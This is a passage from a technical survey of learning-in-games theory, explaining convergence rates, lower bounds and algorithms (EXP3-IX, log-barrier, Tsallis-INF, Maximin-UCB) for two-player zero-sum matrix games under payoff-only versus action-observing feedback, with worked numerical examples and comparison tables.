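These rates don't describe the strategies the players use in a given round. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai proved in 2020 that certain algorithms with the optimal √T regret do not converge in the last iterate, according to *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose the second player in matching pennies always plays (0.5, 0.5), and the first runs multiplicative weights and sees what both heads and tails would have earned. Both have the same expected payoff, but the second player's coins usually won't split evenly. Over T rounds, the total payoff of heads minus that of tails has a standard deviation of 2√T. With the step size that minimises the regret bound, √(2 ln 2/T), a lead of one standard deviation for heads moves the first player's chance of playing heads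 from 0.5 to 0.91. A smaller step would reduce these swings but increase the regret bound. EXP3 has the same problem, and its payoff estimates are noisier.

### A game in which equilibrium play hides the payoffs

Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that any payoff-only algorithm that settles down must learn more slowly. Their proof uses a family of games with two actions per player. The row player loses 1 with the probability shown and 0 otherwise, and the column player wants the row player to lose.

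| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The number ε lies between −1/12 and 1/12, and the row player does not know it.

The column player's equilibrium strategy is (1/2, 1/2) for every ε, since the row player then loses half the time with either row. The row player's equilibrium strategy is to play row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.515 if ε is 0.01 and 0.485 if ε is −0.01. No row strategy is good in both games. If the row player chooses row 1 at most half the time and the true value is +ε, the column player can win with probability at least 1/2 + ε/2 by playing column 2. If the row player chooses row 1 at least half the time and the true value is −ε, the column player can do the same by playing column 1, so the gap is at least ε/2 in both cases.

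The row player has to compare losses to find out which game it is in. If the column player uses (1/2 + δ, 1/2 − δ), row 1 loses with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε and row 2 with probability 1/2 − δ/3. The unknown ε appears only in the product 2δε, so when the column player is exactly at equilibrium (δ = 0), the row player learns nothing about ε, however long it plays.

In the next table, the row player knows δ and only has to distinguish ε = 0.01 from ε = −0.01. The table shows how many plays of row 1 are needed before the standard error of the average loss is as small as the difference between the two games.

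| Column player's chance of column 1 | What the row player could gain by exploiting it | Plays of row 1 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.17 | about 600 |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | about 16,000 |
| 0.51 | 0.003 | about 1.6 million |
| 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

The column player has the same equilibrium strategy in all of these games, so it has nothing to learn. But it can help the row player learn only by playing badly.

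This also explains why the averages converge faster than the play itself. If the column player alternated between columns 1 and 2, its average strategy would be (1/2, 1/2), but δ would be +1/2 or −1/2 in every round, which gives the row player as much information as possible. Last-iterate convergence rules out this cycling.

With a noisy gradient, the row player would see each row's loss against the column played in every round. If the randomness in different cells is independent, both rows lose together with probability 2/9 + ε/6 when the column player is at equilibrium, so the row player could estimate ε from how often that happens. Seeing the column player's actions would also be enough, because the row player could then estimate each cell separately. Fiegel and colleagues point out that this restores the T^(-1/2) rate.

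### Where the exponents come from

After T rounds, the row player can tell ε from −ε only if

ε² · (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_T²)

is at least some constant. If the column player could choose δ = 1/2 in every round, the sum would be T/4, and the row player could detect an ε of order T^(-1/2).

Suppose the players guarantee that the root mean square gap in round t is at most of order t^(-a). The gap is at least |δ|/3, so the average of δ² in round t is at most of order t^(-2a), and the sum over T rounds is at most of order T^(1 − 2a). The smallest ε the row player can detect is then of order T^(a − 1/2). If ε is somewhat smaller than that, the row player can only guess which of the two games it is in, and the gap in round T is of order ε in at least one of them. T^(-a) must therefore be at least of order T^(a − 1/2), so a is at most 1/4.

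Fiegel and colleagues prove this for other ways of averaging the gap over runs. Take the p-th moment, which is the average of gap^p raised to the power 1/p, for p between 0 and 2. Since δ is at most 1, δ² is at most |δ|^p, and the sum is at most of order T^(1 − ap). The smallest detectable ε is of order T^(−(1 − ap)/2), which must not exceed T^(-a), so

a ≤ 1/(2 + p).

The best possible rate is T^(-1/3) for the expected gap (p = 1) and T^(-1/4) for the root mean square gap (p = 2). For larger p, the p-th root of the p-th moment is at least as large as the root mean square, so it cannot shrink faster than T^(-1/4).

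The expected gap can shrink faster than the root mean square gap because it penalizes rare, large deviations less. Suppose the column player may deviate from equilibrium by 0.01 on average. The information the row player gets depends on the square of the deviation, δ². If δ = 0.01 in every round, the average of δ² is 0.0001. If δ = 1/2 in 2% of rounds and 0 in the others, the average is 0.005, so the row player gets 50 times as much information. Rare, large deviations have no such advantage under the root mean square gap, because it also depends on δ².

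The theorem holds even if the players share a random seed and the column player sees the row player's actions and losses, as long as the column player's own draws stay hidden. The constants are small, and the bound for the root mean square, t^(-1/4)/236, falls to 0.0001 after about three million rounds. The bound therefore limits the exponent, but it doesn't show that reaching any practical target takes a long time.

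### The first guarantees for actual play

When Fiegel and colleagues proved their lower bound, the known algorithms converged much more slowly than it allows. In 2023, Cai and colleagues had proved the first last-iterate rates for payoff-only players in zero-sum matrix games: T^(-1/8) with high probability and T^(-1/6) in expectation. Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10 quadrillion rounds at the first rate (a little over 300 million years at one round per second) and a trillion rounds at the second.

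Their algorithm is EXP3-IX with an extra term. In each round it adds εₜ · ln p(a) to the estimated loss of every action a, where p(a) is the action's probability and εₜ shrinks over time. The term lowers the estimated loss most for actions that the player rarely chooses. If εₜ is 0.1, it lowers the loss of an action with probability 0.01 by 0.46. Like the penalties in the methods for noisy gradients, this entropy bonus pulls the players inward but also shifts the equilibrium, here by order εₜ, which limits the convergence rate.

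In the high-probability version, εₜ is t^(-1/8), the step size is t^(-5/8) and the implicit-exploration constant is t^(-3/8). The bonus must fade this slowly to keep the inward pull stronger than the noise and bias of the payoff estimates.

### Playing the average

In 2025 Cai and the same three colleagues improved the high-probability rate to T^(-1/5). Their idea, different from the earlier one, was that if the average of an algorithm's strategies converges quickly, the players could play that average.

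Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in private. The algorithm proposes a strategy in each round, but the player uses the average of all proposals so far. The difficulty is that the hidden algorithm needs to know what its own proposals would have faced, and the opponent never plays its proposals either. With gradient feedback the player can work this out, because payoffs in a matrix game are linear in the opponent's strategy. The gradient against the opponent's average proposal is the average of the gradients against each proposal. If ūₜ is the gradient the player sees in round t, the hidden one is

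uₜ = t · ūₜ − (t − 1) · ūₜ₋₁.

For example, suppose that the hidden algorithms in matching pennies propose the endless cycle from the first section, in which the gap is 1.6 in every round:

| Round | Proposed chances of heads | Chances of heads played | Payoff of heads the first player sees | Hidden payoff it recovers | Gap of the strategies played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
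| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0 | 2 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.63, 0.37 | −0.27 | 3 × (−0.27) − 2 × 0 = −0.8 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 4 × 0 − 3 × (−0.27) = 0.8 | 0 |

The players themselves reach equilibrium in round 4, and neither needs to see the other's strategy. So with exact gradients, last-iterate convergence in these games is no harder than average-iterate convergence. The reduction also works in polymatrix games, where many players are linked in a network of two-player games. It does not work when a player's payoff is not linear in that player's own strategy. It also requires players to compute averages, which last-iterate convergence was partly meant to avoid.

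With payoffs alone, averages converge at T^(-1/2), but the lower bound shows that play itself cannot, so the reduction must lose speed. A payoff-only player has to estimate ūₜ from samples, and the recovery formula multiplies any error by about t. At round 100, a new proposal moves the average only about a hundredth of the way toward itself. To know the hidden payoff to within 0.1, the player must then know the payoff against the average to within 0.001, which takes about a million plays of each action.

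Cai and colleagues have the players hold each average strategy for a block of rounds, mixed with a little uniform play so that they try every action. In block t the uniform share is 1/t and the length is of order t⁴, so each action gets about t³ plays. The estimates are then off by about t^(-3/2), and the recovered payoffs by about t^(-1/2). The regret bound for optimistic multiplicative weights depends on the squares of these errors, which are about 1/t and add up to only about log t. Up to logarithms, the gap is thus of order 1/t after t blocks, which take about t⁵ rounds, and so of order T^(-1/5) after T rounds. Adding up the errors without squaring them would give only T^(-1/7).

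### Exploring together

Fiegel and colleagues match their own lower bound with a simple method. In each round, the two players either both explore or both exploit. When they explore, they play one round of EXP3-IX, which updates their strategies. When they exploit, they play the average of their EXP3-IX strategies so far, without updating them.

To minimise the expected gap, the players explore in round t with probability t^(-1/3). By round one million, they explore 1% of the time and have explored in about 15,000 rounds. After T rounds, they have explored in about T^(2/3) of them, so the gap when they exploit is about (T^(2/3))^(-1/2) = T^(-1/3). The gap when they explore may be as large as 1, but they explore with probability T^(-1/3), so exploring also adds up to T^(-1/3) to the expected gap. To minimise the root mean square gap instead, they explore with probability t^(-1/2), and exploiting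 and exploring each contribute about T^(-1/4).

The players have to explore in the same rounds, because EXP3-IX requires both players to be running it. If each player explored independently 1% of the time, both would explore in only about one round in 10,000. They therefore share one random number u between 0 and 1, drawn before the game starts. Each round, both players add that round's exploration probability to a running total that starts at u, and they explore whenever the total passes a whole number. With u = 0.65 and a constant probability of 0.3, they would explore in rounds 2, 5 and 8. Because u is random, the chance of exploring in any given round is exactly the intended probability.

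Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that players who share a seed are not uncoupled in the usual sense, and that the exploitation rounds serve only to satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the expected gap, which becomes small because exploration rounds become rare. The players still explore infinitely often, using EXP3-IX strategies that may be far from equilibrium, so the gap can become large again and again in every run. The proven constants are so large that, with two actions per player and losses between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an expected gap of 0.01 only after about 170 quadrillion rounds. This is partly because the proof uses loose bounds for simplicity.

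### Regularised EXP3

The second algorithm in *The Harder Path* needs no seed and no averages. It runs EXP3 in a game with a penalty of τ times the strategy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform. This penalty has the same trade-off as Zheng and colleagues' penalty for noisy gradients, so the best τ is again T^(-1/4), and the root mean square gap is of the same order. With two actions per player, the proven bound reaches 0.01 after about 250 billion rounds, far fewer than for the explore-or-exploit method, even though the exponent is worse.

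Players who see only their payoffs do as well here as players who see noisy gradients, because their very noisy estimates for rarely played actions get little weight, as they do in EXP3's regret bound.

The guarantee applies to a horizon T chosen in advance, because τ depends on T. At an earlier round t, the bound is T^(1/4)/t^(1/2). With T = 100 million, the bound is 0.1 after a million rounds and guarantees nothing in the first 10,000. Fiegel and colleagues could not prove convergence with a penalty that fades over time. They attribute this to games in which an equilibrium strategy never uses some action, because the penalised equilibrium can then approach the true one too slowly. To get a guarantee for every round, they run a new copy of the algorithm with a longer horizon alongside the old one and switch to it gradually, but this again requires a shared seed.

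### A guarantee for every round without coordination

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) removes the seed and the horizon by changing the penalty. Instead of entropy it uses the log-barrier, which charges a player −τ · log p(a) for every action a and so becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. If both players use the algorithm, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap in every round t is at most of order

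K · log(t/δ) · t^(-1/4),

where K is the total number of actions of both players.

The new penalty keeps the probabilities of bad actions from becoming negligible. Suppose τ is 0.01 and an action loses 0.5 more per round than the best one. With an entropy penalty, the action's probability at the penalised equilibrium is e^(−50) times that of the best action, so the player will practically never try it. With the log-barrier, its probability is about 0.01/0.5, or 2%. In general, an action's probability times its extra loss is at most about τ. Summed over all K actions, the loss from exploration is at most about Kτ, which is why the gap is proportional to Kτ.

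The log-barrier also makes the updates more stable. Suppose the player tries an action with probability 0.001, loses 1, and estimates the action's loss as 1,000. With a step size of 0.01, EXP3 multiplies the action's weight by e^(−10), which nearly eliminates it. Under the log-barrier, the same estimate reduces the probability by about 1%. The log-barrier's updates are stable in every round, which a high-probability guarantee requires, whereas EXP3's are stable only on average.

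The penalty shrinks like t^(-1/4) and the steps like t^(-3/4), the same schedule that Kim and Alacaoglu use with noisy gradients. Earlier proofs showed that players approach the penalised equilibrium, which is awkward to do when that equilibrium moves as the penalty shrinks. The new proof tracks the size of the penalised gradient at the players' current strategies, which is zero at the penalised equilibrium. In each round, the penalty's pull reduces the square of this size by a fraction of about 1/t, and the noise increases it by about t^(-3/2). These effects balance when the square is of order t^(-1/2), so the size is of order t^(-1/4).

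The proof does not calculate the constants. The paper describes them as probably high in theory but conjectures that they are reasonable in practice. It has no experiments to test this conjecture.

| Algorithm | Rate of the gap | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | Kind of guarantee | Shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3-IX with an entropy bonus | T^(-1/8) | 10 quadrillion | high probability, every round | no |
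| Same, tuned for the expected gap | T^(-1/6) | 1 trillion | expected gap, every round | no |
| Playing the average | T^(-1/5) | 10 billion | high probability, every round | no |
| Explore or exploit | T^(-1/3) | 1 million | expected gap, every round | yes |
| Regularised EXP3 | T^(-1/4) | 100 million | root mean square, horizon fixed in advance | no |
| Log-barrier | T^(-1/4) | 100 million | high probability, every round | no |

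The round counts leave out constants and logarithms. Of these algorithms, only explore-or-exploit reaches T^(-1/3) in expectation, and it requires the players to share a seed.

### Bilinear games over convex sets

In a bilinear game, each player chooses a point from a convex set, such as a way of dividing traffic among routes, and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. Matrix games are the special case in which the points are mixed strategies. Maiti and colleagues prove a last-iterate rate of T^(-1/4) with high probability for all bilinear games. In their setting, players see the exact payoff of the strategies they choose, like the 0.08 in the matching pennies example.

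The algorithm adapts the play-the-average reduction and saves time on exploration. In block t, a player uses its average strategy in about half of the rounds. In the others, it moves a fraction λ = t^(-2) of the way towards a randomly chosen test point. It then compares the payoffs:

(payoff after the small move − (1 − λ) · payoff at the average) / λ.

Suppose λ is 0.01, the average strategies in matching pennies are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3), and the first player's test point is heads. Its chance of heads rises to 0.604 and its payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.0832. The formula gives (0.0832 − 0.0792)/0.01 = 0.4, which is the payoff of heads. If the second player also moves, to a chance of heads of 0.703, the formula gives 0.52 instead. Both players move by order λ, so after dividing by λ, the error caused by the opponent's move does not shrink as λ does.

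Players therefore lose almost nothing by testing every direction. In the version for sampled payoffs, a player needs t⁴ rounds in block t to get t³ useful plays of each action, because it explores uniformly in only a fraction 1/t of its play. Here t³ rounds are enough. The first t blocks then take about t⁴ rounds in total, so the gap of 1/t is about T^(-1/4) after T rounds. The computation is also efficient whenever the players can quickly maximise a linear function over their action sets.

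These results depend on noise-free payoffs, as do the two-payoff methods for continuous games. Fiegel and colleagues' lower bound, which gives the exponent 1/4 for matrix games with sampled payoffs, does not apply here, because a row player who could read exact payoffs in their games would find ε from even a tiny deviation by the column player. Players with exact payoffs may therefore be able to converge faster.

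### Games with a pure equilibrium

The games behind the lower bound are hard because the column player's equilibrium strategy gives both rows the same expected payoff. A game can also have a pure equilibrium, in which each player always plays one action. In the following game, where the entries are the row player's payoffs and g is positive, the equilibrium is row 1 against column 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
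|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | g |
| Row 2 | −g | 0 |

When the column player plays column 1, row 1's payoff is g higher than row 2's, so the row player keeps getting useful information as play approaches equilibrium. With payoff noise of variance 1, the row player needs about 1/g² plays to detect the difference.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, show how much this helps. Both players run Tsallis-INF, a bandit algorithm based on Tsallis entropy, and see only their sampled payoffs. Their regret is at most of order

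c₁ · log T + √(c₂ · T),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. The constant c₁ grows as the differences between actions shrink. The constant c₂ can be much smaller than the number of actions if the equilibria use few actions or lie close to the boundary, and it is zero if the game has a pure equilibrium. The average strategies then converge at a rate of (log T)/T, nearly as fast as with gradients. So payoff-only players can beat T^(-1/2) in some games, even with noisy payoffs.

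In games with a pure equilibrium, the strategies that Ito and colleagues' players actually use also converge. Hait and colleagues give a rate of T^(-1/2) when the pure equilibrium is unique, but warn that the constants can be arbitrarily large. In the example, this happens as g approaches zero. The row player needs only a handful of plays to tell the rows apart when g = 0.5, but about 10,000 when g = 0.01. This result is consistent with the lower bound because, for any fixed number of rounds, there is a game in which the players have not yet begun to benefit.

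Pure equilibria also help a payoff-only learner whose opponent does not run the same algorithm. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) compares guarantees on Nash regret, the learner's shortfall from the game's equilibrium value. If either player would do strictly worse by deviating from a pure equilibrium, a 2026 algorithm by Ito and colleagues keeps this regret at order log T against any opponent. Without that assumption, the regret can grow like √T even if the learner knows the game is one of a fixed, finite list of games with two actions per player.

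A short list doesn't help. Suppose it contains two games with the same value but different equilibrium strategies for the learner. An opponent who knows which game it is can stay so close to its own equilibrium that the learner's payoffs in the two games differ by only ε. Telling the games apart takes about 1/ε² rounds. Until then, whatever the learner plays, it can lose an amount of order ε per round in at least one of the games, for a total of order 1/ε. Over T rounds, the opponent maximizes this loss by choosing ε of about T^(-1/2), which makes the total about √T.

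## How much speed returns when players also see each other's actions?

In zero-sum matrix games, players who also see each other's actions can make the strategies they play converge at a rate of T^(-1/2) with high probability, while players who see only their payoffs can do no better than T^(-1/4). Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds instead of 100 million.

### One payoff, one entry of the matrix

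The payoff-only lower bound rests on a game in which the unknown ε cancels out of the row player's average payoffs when the column player is at equilibrium. If the row player sees the column, it can group its payoffs by column, and ε no longer cancels. It then needs about 600 plays of row 1 to tell ε = 0.01 from ε = −0.01, whichever columns the opponent chooses. A payoff-only player can be as fast only if the opponent always plays the same column.

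When players see each other's actions, they know which entry of the payoff matrix each payoff samples. Both see the same two actions and the same payoff, so they can keep identical tables of average payoffs without communicating.

### Where the other side's action is visible

The dueling bandit also provides this feedback, as posted prices and published bids do. A learner shows a user two options, such as two answers from a language model, and asks which is better. Hait and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the first option and the other picks the second. The learner picks both, so it knows both actions.

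The opponent can be nature instead of a person. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) treats a clinical trial as such a game when nature's action, some characteristic of the patient, becomes known only after the treatment.

In ride-sharing, by contrast, a firm may see the results of a competitor's decisions without knowing how the competitor matched riders with drivers on a given day (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023, *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*).

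### Why a little random play is not enough

A natural plan is to estimate the payoff matrix and play the equilibrium of the estimate, but play uniformly at random with probability α. With d actions per player, an action that a player would otherwise avoid then has probability α/d. An entry that both players would avoid has probability (α/d)², because both have to explore in the same round. After t rounds, the estimate of that entry is off by about d/(α√t). Exploring also adds about α to the gap. The two errors are equal when α = √d · t^(-1/4), so the bound on the gap is of order √d · t^(-1/4), as Hait and colleagues prove.

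That exponent is no better than the one for players who see only their own payoffs. A lone player using the same plan would collect about αt/d samples of each action and reach a rate of t^(-1/3), so uniform exploration slows convergence more when there is an opponent.

Lone players have a better method, which is to drop an action once the data show that it can't be the best and to explore only the rest. Every action still in use is then nearly as good as the best one, so testing it costs little. In a game this breaks down even when the equilibrium is pure. Here is the example that Hait and colleagues use, with the row player's payoffs and a small unknown ε > 0:

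| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | −ε | 0 |

Row 1 against column 1 is an equilibrium. Row 3 against column 3 is nearly one, with a gap of 2ε, because the row player could gain ε by switching to row 2 and the column player could gain ε by switching to column 2. But playing row 3 against column 3 always yields zeros. To learn ε, the players have to play row 2 against column 3 or row 3 against column 2, and both pairs have a gap of 1 + ε. If the players drop these pairs early, they never find out how close row 3 against column 3 is to an equilibrium.

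### Solving the estimated game with a log-barrier

Hait and colleagues get around this with an algorithm that never drops an action. It runs in epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of each epoch, the players average the payoffs they saw for each entry in the previous epoch. They then add a log-barrier of strength γ to the estimated game and compute its equilibrium. They play those strategies until the epoch ends, so they update only about 20 times in a million rounds.

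Setting the derivatives to zero gives each action's probability as

γ / (s + dγ),

where s is how much less the action earns than the player's whole strategy, according to the estimates. No action can look more than dγ better than the strategy itself, since a probability can't exceed 1.

This rule protects the players from their own estimation errors. The estimated payoff of an action with probability x is off by about 1/√(xt), which grows as x shrinks. But s grows faster, like γ/x. With d = 3, γ = 0.01 and t = 10,000:

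| Probability of the action | How much worse it looks | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The estimates are accurate to about 0.02 for actions that look nearly as good as the rest, and are poor only for actions that look so bad that the error doesn't matter. If γ shrinks like t^(-1/2), the gap shrinks at the same rate.

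In the 3×3 game with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the algorithm has both players use (0.67, 0.015, 0.32) once their estimates are accurate. The gap is 0.03. The two entries that contain ε come up about once in 100 rounds, so after 10,000 rounds the players know ε to within about 0.1. This error is as large as ε itself, but the second action still looks more than 0.6 worse than the rest of the strategy, so the players have no reason to refine their estimate. They converge without learning the gap of every pair, the step at which methods from the single-player problem fail.

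The averages come from the previous epoch, when the probabilities were different. If an action's probability could jump from 0.001 to 0.5 between epochs, the players would rely on an estimate from very few samples. The hardest part of the proof shows that no probability can rise by more than a factor of 16d from one epoch to the next.

The bound is of order d² · t^(-1/2), up to logarithms, and holds for all rounds simultaneously. Its constants are large, so with two actions per player and a 5% chance of failure, the proof guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 140 billion rounds. Regularised EXP3 needs 250 billion with payoffs alone, which is the same order of magnitude, so at this accuracy the theorem by itself doesn't show much benefit from seeing actions.

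### Reducing the cost of many actions

Zhang reduces the factor d² to √d, which is the best possible because a game with identical columns is an ordinary bandit problem with d actions.

The method builds on playing the average. Players who see only their payoffs lose accuracy when they work out what their hidden algorithm would have earned against the opponent's proposals, because this step multiplies every error by about t.

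Players who see actions can reweight their samples instead. Suppose the opponent would show heads 90% of the time under its hidden strategy but shows heads 50% of the time under the strategy it plays. The player weights each heads round by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each tails round by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average payoff is then what the player would have earned against the hidden strategy. The player can compute that strategy by rerunning the opponent's algorithm on the observations they share, so the method depends on both players using it.

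In rounds with large ratios the estimates are noisy, so the players take smaller steps and give the proposals less weight in the average, and a correction pulls the hidden strategies back towards the played ones. Play proceeds in phases, each of which halves the gap and takes about four times as long as the one before, which gives the exponent of 1/2.

The next table uses the proven dependence on d and leaves out constants and logarithms. All four bounds hold with high probability.

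| Method | Sees the opponent's actions | Rounds for a gap ε | With 10 actions and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the average | no | d/ε⁵ | 100 billion |
| Estimated equilibrium plus uniform play | yes | d²/ε⁴ | 10 billion |
| Hait and colleagues | yes | d⁴/ε² | 100 million |
| Zhang | yes | d/ε² | 100,000 |

With the constants included, Zhang's schedule improves on that of Hait and colleagues only in larger games. With two actions, it takes at least 290 billion rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.01, about twice as many as theirs. With ten actions, it takes at least 2 trillion, compared with 140 trillion for theirs.

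### Security games in simulation

Hait and colleagues tested their algorithm on two simulated security games, in which a mobile defender protects targets on a 7-by-7 grid. One game has five attackers and a 61×21 payoff matrix, and the other has four attackers and a 39×35 matrix. They ran each game ten times for 10 million rounds and compared their algorithm with five other methods. Four of these use only payoffs, and the fifth is the equilibrium estimated with uniform play.

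The algorithm had a smaller gap than all five comparison methods in both games. From round 10,000 on, most of the methods converged at about the rate theory predicts. Only the comparison with the fifth method separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the extra information.

The runs probably used a lighter barrier than the theorem requires. With 61 actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the theorem's γ is still about 8 after 10 million rounds. Players with a barrier that heavy would choose almost uniformly among their actions.

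### When the opponent does not cooperate

All of these rates assume that both players run the same algorithm. A learner facing an arbitrary opponent isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium, because the opponent may never play an equilibrium strategy. We can still measure how much the learner earns.

Regret against the best fixed action is a poor measure here. If an opponent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the numbers of heads and tails will differ by about 80 on average. The best fixed action in hindsight therefore earns about 80, while any learner earns 0 on average. Maiti and colleagues prove that in every 2×2 game whose only equilibrium uses all the actions, some opponent causes regret of order √T over T rounds, even if the learner knows the matrix.

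Nash regret avoids this problem by comparing the learner's payoffs with the value of the game. A learner who knows the matrix can keep Nash regret at zero or below by playing its equilibrium strategy. For a learner who doesn't know the matrix, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a bound of order √(mkT) against any opponent, up to logarithms, where m and k are the two players' numbers of actions. Their algorithm estimates each entry by its average observed payoff plus a bonus, which is larger for entries seen less often, and plays the equilibrium strategy of this optimistic matrix. If the learner earns less than the value in some round, the shortfall is at most about the bonus of the entry played, and each visit to an entry reduces its bonus.

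Optimism matters because an opponent can withhold information. O'Donoghue and colleagues show this with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payoff matrix at random each round and plays its equilibrium. In their example, the learner is unsure of one entry, and the opponent's equilibrium strategy never reveals it. The learner draws the wrong value half the time, and then plays a losing action half the time, so it keeps losing 0.25 per round on average. By contrast, a lone player using Thompson sampling can suffer large losses only while it is learning something.

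This optimistic bound is no better than the √(kT) bound of EXP3, which needs only payoffs. But O'Donoghue and colleagues find that optimistic algorithms beat EXP3 in experiments on random matrices.

### What a payoff-only learner cannot tell apart

Two possible games are enough to hold a payoff-only learner's Nash regret at order √T. The pair that Ito and colleagues use also shows how much seeing actions would help. In one of the games, the learner's payoffs are:

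| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

In the other game, the two rows are swapped. Both games have a value of 0. Each entry is an average of actual payoffs, which are always +1 or −1.

Suppose the opponent plays column 2 in 1% of 10,000 rounds. The good row wins 50% of the time and the bad row 49.5%. A payoff-only learner needs roughly all 10,000 rounds to detect that difference. If it plays the bad row half the time, its total payoff is about 50 lower than if it had always played the good row.

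A learner who sees the opponent's columns can restrict attention to the 100 or so rounds in which the opponent played column 2. In those rounds, the good row wins half the time and the bad row never wins, so a single win identifies the good row. The learner loses a few points in total.

### Correcting the strategy as the opponent moves

Seeing the opponent's actions helps only if the learner uses them well. Maiti and colleagues show that three standard approaches can have Nash regret of order √T even in 2×2 games: multiplicative weights, the optimistic algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues, and playing the equilibrium of the estimated matrix.

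In the third case, the estimated equilibrium strategy is off by about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. An opponent who knows the true matrix can exploit that error to win about 0.01 per round. If the learner keeps its strategy fixed for the next T = 10,000 rounds, it loses about 100, which is √T.

Maiti and colleagues' algorithm starts from the same estimate but adjusts its strategy slightly after every round. When the opponent plays column 1, the learner shifts about 0.0001 of probability towards the row that does better against column 1, and it never moves more than about 0.01 from its starting point. If the opponent keeps playing the same column to exploit the error in the estimate, the learner reaches a better strategy within about 100 rounds, having lost about 1 in total. If the opponent alternates between columns instead, its gains and losses nearly cancel. The learner re-estimates the matrix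 every time the number of rounds doubles, so the total loss grows with log T instead of √T.

The bound for 2×2 games with a unique equilibrium is of order

log T / Δ³ + (log T)² / Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. In simulations of up to 100 million rounds against three kinds of opponent, the regret of EXP3 and of the optimistic algorithm grew roughly like √T, while that of the new algorithm grew more and more slowly.

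Seeing the opponent's action is crucial. Maiti and colleagues also consider a learner who sees a noisy payoff for every entry of the matrix in every round, but not which column the opponent played. That learner's regret is still of order √T in the worst case, even in 2×2 games, because it can't tell which way to adjust its strategy.

Earlier work left open whether logarithmic regret is possible in larger games when the learner sees only one payoff per round. An opponent can avoid playing some columns for long periods, so the learner may know some entries well and others hardly at all. Zhang solves this for every finite matrix game in a September 2026 paper on Nash regret. The learner assumes an entry has the maximum payoff until it has seen that entry often enough, then makes the same kind of small corrections, with wider ranges where its estimates are less certain. For each matrix A, the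 regret is at most C(A) · (log T)², even against an opponent who knows the matrix and the learner's current strategy.

This does not conflict with the √(d/t) limit on how fast play can converge, because the constant depends on the game.

### When payoffs alone are enough

In games with a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff, payoff-only learners can have logarithmic regret too. Ito and colleagues prove this for Tsallis-INF, with a constant that depends on how much each player loses by deviating.

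Let a be the least the learner loses by deviating from the equilibrium, and b the least the opponent loses. The opponent can confuse the learner only by deviating, and each deviation gives the learner at least b. With two rows, C deviations raise the learner's regret by at most about √(C · log T / a) but give it at least C · b, so the net increase is at most about log T / (4ab). Ito and colleagues prove that in some games every payoff-only learner loses at least order 1/(ab), unless √T is smaller.

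In games without a pure equilibrium, the benchmark is weaker. It is the pure-strategy maximin value, the most that a single action can guarantee. Tsallis-INF's regret against this benchmark is bounded by a constant that doesn't grow with T. But in matching pennies the benchmark is −1, so even a player who loses every round has zero regret against it.

| Games | Payoff only | Payoff plus actions |
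|---|---|---|
| Every finite matrix game | √T | (log T)² |
| The learner has a pure equilibrium strategy | √T | log T |
| Strict pure equilibrium | log T | log T |

The last row suggests that seeing actions is worthless in games with a strict pure equilibrium, but the constants differ. For learners who see actions, Ito and colleagues use an algorithm called Maximin-UCB, which plays the row with the best worst case in the optimistic matrix. Its regret depends on how far the individual entries fall below the benchmark. They compare the algorithms on two games like these, both with an equilibrium at row 1 and column 1:

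| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.01 |
| Row 2 | −1, −0.01 | −1, 1 |

After a million rounds, and leaving out constant factors, the bounds on regret are:

| Algorithm | Feedback | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis-INF | payoff only | 14 | 1,400 |
| Maximin-UCB | payoff plus actions | 1,400 | 14 |
| Maiti and colleagues | payoff plus actions | 200 | 16 million |

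In game 2 the opponent can mislead a payoff-only learner by deviating, and loses only 0.01 by doing so. In game 1 Maximin-UCB may need many visits to the entry −0.01 before ruling it out. Nobody knows yet whether one algorithm can match the better of these two bounds in every game.

### How large the constants can be

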